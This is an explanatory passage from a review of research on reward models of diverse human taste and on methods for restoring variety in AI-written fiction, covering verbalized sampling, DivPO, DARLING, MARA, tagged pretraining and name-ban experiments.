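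Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model predicted several separate peaks more often when raters disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6 percent of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5 percent of those with a wider range, and 63.2 percent of those with both low and high ratings. The trend is in the right direction, but there are many false alarms. About 43 percent of all responses had ratings at least two points apart, and this share works out to only about 53 percent among the responses for which the model predicted several peaks.

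### Ignorance or disagreement?

A wide spread in a reward model's predicted ratings can mean that readers disagree or that the model has too little information. The model might predict anything from 1 to 5 for a story told as a knitting pattern because its training data included nothing similar, even if nearly every reader would give the story a 4. It might predict the same range for a sentimental wedding toast because half of readers love such toasts and half can't stand them.

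One way to separate the two is to train several copies of the reward model on different samples of the data. If copy θ predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, the total variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma_\theta^2]}_{\text{predicted disagreement}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mu_\theta)}_{\text{uncertainty about the model}}$$

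If every copy of the reward model predicts a wide range of ratings around the same mean, readers probably differ. If each copy predicts a narrow range but their means are far apart, the model needs more data. This test can fail because all the copies may be wrong in the same way. A more direct check is to collect many new ratings for the texts with the widest predicted spread. More training data should also reduce the spread caused by too little data, but not the spread caused by real disagreement.

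The diffusion model's spread seems to mix disagreement among readers with the model's own inability to tell some texts apart. Each training example gave one score per labelled quality rather than separate scores from different readers, so when similar texts have different scores, the model can learn a wide spread for either reason.

Wang and colleagues' results show that the spread partly reflects ignorance. They had the model choose the best of several answers and discarded the 30 percent of choices it was least certain about. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 50.8 to 57.0 percent. Because maths answers are right or wrong, a spread that predicts mistakes on them isn't measuring differences in taste. The spread is useful for deciding when to distrust a score, but a developer who treated it as disagreement might generate several versions of a story even when readers all like the same one.

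### Predicting new readers

Vote shares and score distributions don't show whether the same people like the same texts. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking people to rank several responses, and a result by Qin and colleagues, reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), supports this. Identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, which link several preferences of the same person.

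Researchers can test this by leaving some readers out of training. They then give the reward model a few of one such reader's choices and have it predict the rest. If the model is a set of weighted reward functions, they multiply each function's weight by the probability it gave to the choices they supplied. In the earlier example of three endings, 60 percent of readers rank them A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Suppose readers follow their ranking 90 percent of the time and a new reader picks A over B. The chance that this reader has the first ranking rises from 60 to 93 percent, and the predicted chance of choosing A over C rises from 58 to about 84 percent. A model that had learned only the vote shares would stay at 58 percent.

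Readers' own inconsistency limits how accurate such predictions can be. If self-agreement is *s*, the highest possible accuracy lies in the range

$$s \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

If readers agree with their own earlier choices 70 percent of the time, a reward model can predict their choices with at most 70 percent accuracy when some readers have firm tastes and the others guess, and at most 82 percent when everyone is equally consistent. In the first case, an accuracy of 68 percent would be close to the limit, although it would look mediocre against a target of 100.

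The test should also use texts that the model didn't see in training. Otherwise, the model could do well by memorising which stories appealed to the same people, without being able to recognise what those stories have in common.

### Do the stories reflect the spread?

Passing all these tests makes no difference to the stories if training uses only the average score. Wang and colleagues' RLHF experiment averaged the diffusion model's 32 samples and 19 qualities into a single number. The resulting chatbot scored 74.8 on the benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models. That suggests the diffusion model gives better average scores, but the experiment didn't use the predicted disagreement, and MT-Bench doesn't measure variety.

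They did use the spread in a separate test of choosing among existing answers, where they subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each average. This improved the results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. For fiction, though, subtracting the spread would have the same drawback as the cautious score that Siththaranjan and colleagues used for safety, because both penalize divisive stories.

To test whether the reward model's estimate of disagreement affects the stories, researchers would need two writing models that differ only in whether their training used that estimate. New readers would then judge sets of stories from each. The researchers would also need to state the goal of the training, because the estimate could be used to make a model write in proportion to readers' tastes or to make it avoid anything divisive, with opposite results.

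### Can AI-generated readers stand in for people?

All of this takes many hours of reading, so researchers may want to use language models in place of readers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on music in *Tastes without distinction*. For each of 9,249 people from a 2012 US survey on the arts, they gave three language models the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income, and urban or rural location, and asked whether that person liked each of 17 genres. Repeating this 60 times per person produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

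Real respondents liked 24 percent of the genres on average, while the simulated ones liked between 40 and 46 percent. About 19 percent of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82 percent of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

The simulated people's tastes were also connected in the wrong ways. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre was associated with liking another, for all 136 pairs of genres. The average strength was similar, at 0.25 for simulated people and 0.26 for real ones, but the strengths of individual pairs were almost unrelated between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.06. The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 in real people and 0.04 in simulated ones, while that between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 in real people and 0.61 in simulated ones. The measure doesn't show direction, so the hip-hop figure may mean that simulated fans of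 one genre tend to dislike the other.

Stereotypes may explain part of this. Women in the survey were about 11 percentage points more likely than comparable men to enjoy Broadway musicals, and the simulation widened that gap by another 45 points. A model given only someone's demographics has little basis for predicting different tastes for similar people, but a reward model of taste has to learn those differences.

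Ma and colleagues set a ceiling for model performance by comparing repeated random samples from the human survey with the original. This shows how much results vary with the choice of respondents, but not how consistently each person would answer if asked again. The study concerns genres rather than particular works, and all three language models date from early 2025. Newer models might do better, especially if given a person's past choices instead of demographics.

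Repeating the questions wouldn't expose bad simulations. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to predict people's choices of travel destinations, restaurants and products. Each model's most likely choices soon stabilized over repeated runs, but different models disagreed strongly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between Meta's Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, more than the 0.13 to 0.33 produced by changing the prompt. A simulated reader can therefore answer very consistently and still reflect the choice of model more than any human taste.

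Simulated readers are useful for checking software, because researchers can give them known tastes and see whether a method recovers them. But they can't validate a reward model of human taste, particularly when the readers and the reward model come from similar language models and may share the same mistakes.

### A proposed test for short stories

One possible protocol, with numbers meant as a starting point, uses 100 story requests. Each request has four stories of about 500 words, written by a mix of people, base models and chatbots. Each of 500 readers reads the stories for eight requests, so each story has about 40 readers. Recruiting readers through libraries or reading groups and supervising their sessions would reduce the risk that they let a chatbot answer.

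Readers rank the four stories for each request, with ties allowed, and rate each story on a five-point scale with fixed meanings, from "I wanted to stop reading" to "I would send this to a friend". The four thresholds between these labels are enough to anchor the scale and check whether a bell curve fits. Two weeks later, every reader repeats two of the eight requests with the stories in a different order and says whether they remember them. This gives 1,000 repeated rankings, or 6,000 repeated pairs.

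The researchers set aside 25 requests and 125 readers before training any reward model, and publish their criteria for success in advance:

| Test | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on new pairs | squared error minus sampling error | a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares |
| Range of ratings for new stories | Wasserstein distance to the ratings of 20 readers | the overall distribution of ratings, and the ratings of the other 20 readers |
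| Choices by new readers on new stories | accuracy after seeing their rankings for other requests | accuracy without those rankings, and the ceiling from repeated choices |
| Ignorance | change in predicted spread as training data doubles | the spread in readers' actual ratings |
| New stories from a trained writing model | share of new readers who give at least one of four stories the top rating | a writing model trained only on the average score |

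Inconsistent readers should stay in the main analysis, because their inconsistency may reflect real indifference between two similar stories. A second analysis could exclude readers who fail attention checks. The researchers should report results separately for divisive stories and for uncontroversial ones with similar average ratings, so that a model can't succeed just by predicting more disagreement for stories with middling ratings.

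At ordinary reading speed, each request would take about ten minutes, including the questions. Ten sessions for each of the 500 readers would take roughly 830 hours and cost about $17,000 at $20 an hour, not counting the cost of commissioning human stories and testing the writing models. A reward model that passed the first two tests but failed to predict new readers' responses could still help a developer find divisive stories, but the developer couldn't use it to choose other stories for the people who dislike them.

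## What restores variety, and what does it cost?

Some remedies change a finished model's sampling settings or the wording of requests, and others change its training. Evaluating any of them requires measuring both the variety and the quality of the output, because random letters would be extremely varied but useless as writing.

### Turning up the temperature

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature. A temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives the word "river" a probability of 90 percent. Nine other good words get 1 percent each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens get one in a million each:

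| Temperature | River | Nine other good words | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

The good alternatives together never get more than about 19 percent of the probability, because most of what "river" loses goes to nonsense. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same pattern in real models, whose probabilities have a sharp peak and a long tail that mixes good and bad tokens.

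Cutoff rules try to remove the bad tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely ones, while min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the leading token's. Either could work in the invented example, where every good word is more likely than any nonsense. But when Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed a text from each possible next token and had a judge model assess the results, they found many good tokens ranked below bad ones. Any cutoff must then discard some good tokens or keep some bad ones. The losses multiply with each step, so a rule that discards half the good continuations at each of ten steps leaves only about one in a thousand of the good texts.

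At settings that kept at least 80 percent of the output valid, the average embedding distance was 0.25 with no cutoff, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. It reached 0.40 with an ideal filter that allowed only valid tokens in the first two steps. Scores varied a good deal around these averages, but the averages suggest sampling settings recover only part of the available variety.

### The dispute over min-p and prompting

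Jiang and colleagues had also tried min-p, but responses remained very similar. They therefore concluded in the first version of their paper that developers needed to change how they train models.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other ways of using a model, and that Jiang and colleagues hadn't shown that any change in training would work better. They also doubt that min-p was a fair test. An earlier reanalysis led by Schaeffer found that the inventors of min-p had left a third of the scores out of their first human evaluation. Neither of their two human evaluations showed that min-p had an advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

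Schaeffer and colleagues then tested prompting. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording only added the word "creative", and another told the model to work out what most models would write and do something else. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, the effective number of directions in which one model's embeddings varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. For all models together, it rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

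The gain in ideas was less clear. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of responses that the labelling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Some of those may be startling metaphors and others muddled ones, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality. Their experiment shows that measured variety can rise without training, but it doesn't show that users get more good ideas.

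### Asking for five answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues named their paper after, the prompt tells the model to generate five possible responses, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. Users who want more unusual results can ask for responses with probabilities below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a tuned model returns the most typical answer to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets a familiar joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities should get a spread closer to what the base model learned. In one example, they asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary request, all three stories they show begin with a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's home. With verbalized sampling, a friend moves to Patagonia in one story,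 the last star goes out in another, and a DJ collapses in the middle of a song in the third.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under the ordinary request. Each test used 30 responses in six lists of five, so only 60 of the 435 possible pairs come from the same list. Most of the gain must therefore come from differences between lists, not just from the model avoiding repetition within each one. Variety between lists matters if many users make the same request.

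Human raters also judged pairs of texts, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One response per request | Five responses, no probabilities | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list alone produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but did little for poems and stories, so the request for probabilities seems to matter there.

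These raters judged only variety, and nobody in the study asked readers whether the more varied stories were also good. The quality scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the method's poems scored about as well as those from other methods. But Zhang and colleagues report that the basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. A version that had the model reason first avoided the drop and improved quality in larger models. The method also makes the model write five stories for a user who may want only one.

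Verbalized sampling recovers much of the diversity that training removes, but not all. Zhang and colleagues tested the poem task on Tulu 3, a family of open models with 70 billion parameters. The base model's diversity was 45.4 percent. With an ordinary request, diversity fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30 percent throughout.

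### Models that can describe a distribution but not follow it

Jang, Kim and Lee's (2026) *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* offers an explanation for why asking for probabilities helps. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. But it gave the correct percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78 percent of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent.

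Raising the temperature can't correct such a strong preference. For some targets, the model's top option was more than a million times as likely as the next. Restoring a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the model's interface allows at most 2.

Base models weren't reliable either, but the tuned version did worse in all three families that Jang and colleagues compared. In a fourth family, OLMo 2, they measured the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, which was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

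A model can easily repeat a 70 to 30 split that is already in the prompt, so this contrast alone doesn't show that it has learned a distribution. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more convincing because the prompts didn't contain the answers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, and its answers differed from the real distribution by 0.46 on average. Asking it once to estimate the distribution reduced the error to 0.22. But nobody can list every possible story with its probability, as one can with the five possible answers to a survey question.

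*String Seed of Thought*, from the AI research lab Sakana AI, describes another method, in which the prompt tells the model to write a random string and then work out its answer from the string. The lab reports that reasoning models using this method came close to true random sampling. On NoveltyBench, which tests how many different answers a model gives, the method beat the alternatives in all six categories while maintaining quality.

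This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o still failed when it had to follow a sampling procedure step by step, because the random number it started from was biased. A longer string may help because many biased choices can combine into a fair one. If a model chooses twenty digits independently, each with a 70 percent chance of being even, and calls heads when their sum is even, it will call heads almost exactly half the time. The method fails if the model writes the same string every time.

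### Choosing rarer examples for preference training

Prompts leave the model's default behaviour unchanged. Several groups have instead changed post-training, including Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, who worked on creative writing. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO formula and changed only which pairs it learns from. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

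1. The model writes many responses to a request.
2. A reward model scores each response.
3. The program forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A setting ρ determines how far each group extends from the best or worst score.
4. It picks the rarest response in the high-scoring group as "chosen" and the most common one in the low-scoring group as "rejected". Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words or another model's judgment.
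5. DPO trains the model on this pair.

Here is an invented example with five metaphors:

| Response | Score | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river. | 10 | 60% |
| Time is a patient river. | 9 | 20% |
| Time is a landlord who keeps raising the rent. | 8 | 0.5% |
| Time is a clock. | 2 | 10% |
| Time is a Tuesday sandwich. | 0 | 0.1% |

Ordinary DPO would pair the best response with the worst, so it would favour the river over the sandwich. With ρ at 25 percent, DivPO's high-scoring group contains the two rivers and the landlord, and its low-scoring group the clock and the sandwich. It therefore favours the landlord over the clock. The reward model scores the river above the landlord, so DivPO gives up a little predicted quality for variety, and ρ limits how much.

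Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO by having Llama 3.1 invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. DivPO produced up to 30.1 percent more variety than the original model and up to 45.6 percent more than DPO with freshly written responses. A reward model also scored DivPO's output higher in quality than that DPO version's. For stories, they report a 74.6 percent increase in variety, with win rates similar to standard methods.

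### Rewarding variety within a group

A reinforcement learning method can make variety part of the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call theirs DARLING. It compares a group of responses to the same request and multiplies each one's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning:

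$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \frac{\text{number of other responses that differ from } y_i}{n-1}$$

In the researchers' example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on the word "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its multiplier is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so their multiplier is 1. If a bug joke had a quality score of 9, its reward would be 6, which is less than the 7 that one of the remaining jokes would earn with a score of 7. Because the quality score is multiplied, a bad joke can't earn much just by being different.

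A classifier trained on human judgments decides whether two responses are equivalent. Li and colleagues trained models on 10,000 WildChat requests and compared DARLING with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with DivPO:

| Model and training | Win rate on general requests | Creative-writing score | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
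| with GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, original | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DivPO kept most of the smaller model's variety but improved quality less than GRPO did. DARLING scored best on both variety and quality. The researchers think rewarding variety leads the model to try more kinds of responses during training, which helps it find better ones.

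GPT-4o judged the responses to general requests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing, with no human readers in either comparison. The classifier that counted different responses was also trained on the same human judgments as the one that supplied the reward, so the model may have learned what the counting classifier treats as different.

One example shows a drawback that these scores may not reflect. A user asked where to shop for a leather wallet and wanted one suggestion with no reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but it added reasons every time.

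### Raising the reward of rare responses

GX-Chen and colleagues derived their remedy from the closed-form optimum. Two good responses are equally likely at the optimum if the rarer one's extra reward exactly offsets its lower probability in the reference model. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good response that the reference model often gives as an anchor. It then raises the reward of every other good response *y* to

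$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = r(\text{anchor}) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{anchor})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a model starts out writing 90 percent reunions and 10 percent partings, and both earn a reward of 1. Ordinary training would preserve that split. With β = 0.1, MARA adds 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, to the reward for a parting, which makes the optimum 50 to 50. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

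The developer still has to decide which responses are good enough to qualify, and MARA treats all of those as equally desirable. It also equalises the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. If there are a thousand acceptable texts about a reunion and only ten about a parting, giving all 1,010 the same probability would still produce reunions 99 percent of the time. Long texts are also difficult because the log-probabilities of two good stories can easily differ by 100. At β = 0.1 the bonus would then be 10, which could outweigh the original rewards.

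### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

All three training methods start from a model that has already been through SFT, which can itself remove much of the variety, as it did in Olmo 3. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to prevent that loss by separating what a story is about from how well the model writes it.

Before pretraining, another model tags each passage with features such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags first and then the passage. The example responses in SFT also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It therefore learns how to answer a request with given tags, without learning to favor the tags that are common in the SFT examples. When a user makes a request, the model writes tags and then a story that fits them, and the user sees only the story.

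Springer and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had a judge model label eight features of each, including genre, location and the main character's name. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the average entropy of these labels was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags prevented about 85 percent of the loss of entropy. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was almost unchanged, at 62.3 percent compared with 62.4.

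The main drawback is that developers have to add the tags before pretraining. When Springer and colleagues introduced them only at SFT, the stories were not much more varied than after ordinary SFT. A judge model scored story quality, and by its scores the method gave better combinations of quality and variety than ordinary SFT. In the published examples, ordinary SFT produced a girl called Alice with a heart "as vast as the ocean", while a tagged model wrote that "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another". The second opening is less predictable, but it isn't clearly better. The models were small, and the experiment stopped at SFT, so later preference training might still reduce the variety.

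### Can a model be too varied?

More variety is not always an improvement, and the right amount depends on what people would write. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people by measuring how likely two independent responses to the same request are to match. If response *y* has probability *p*(*y*), this collision probability is

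$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

Four equally common answers give a value of 0.25, and two give 0.5. If people's answers have a value of 0.25 and a model's have 0.5, the ratio is 2, and the model effectively has half as many answers as people do. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's. For longer responses, average similarity replaces exact matches.

They fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four were too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human answers, all four models' ratios came close to 1. The researchers repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, where the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to it, so the overly varied models became less varied.

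A theorem supports this result. If *p* is the human distribution and *q* is the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore have nearly the right variety. But this guarantee is weak for stories. An average error of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which limits the gap between the two collision probabilities only to 2.2. Since collision probabilities can't differ by more than 1, that limit rules nothing out.

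Fiction also lacks an obvious target. A developer could collect many human stories for each request, but matching their full range would mean reproducing the dull and careless ones too. Choosing only the good ones would again require deciding whose taste counts.

### Does banning one name install another?

Developers could also try to remove particular habits, such as the names Elara and Elias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. They also separated each model's usual names, which at least 2 percent of the characters in its ordinary stories had, from new ones.

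| Method | Chance of a shared usual name | Chance of a shared new name | Characters in English stories with real first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.0% | about 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 most common names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model reviews the names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

Banning the names created new habits. One model began to use Hemlock and another Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases, so training can also replace one habit with another. The ban still reduced the total chance of a shared name from 7.3 percent to about 1.6 percent, but it led the models to invent many unnatural names. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

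The researchers' own method, speculative naming, keeps a running count of the names used in earlier stories. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program rejects any set containing a name that has become too common, fills in the blanks and updates the count. Proposing sets of names without using the count reduced shared names by 89 percent on average, and the strictest version of the full method reduced them by 95 percent. It uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. It also needs a record of earlier stories. A company could keep that record across all its users, but a single user's chatbot session could not.

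Three people, including the study's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the names from speculative naming more natural than the ordinary ones in six of the eight comparisons where a majority had a preference. On creativity, they preferred the ordinary stories in seven of ten. Either result could be due to chance. Because they saw only two stories at a time, this test measures whether the new names make a story worse, not whether people value the variety.
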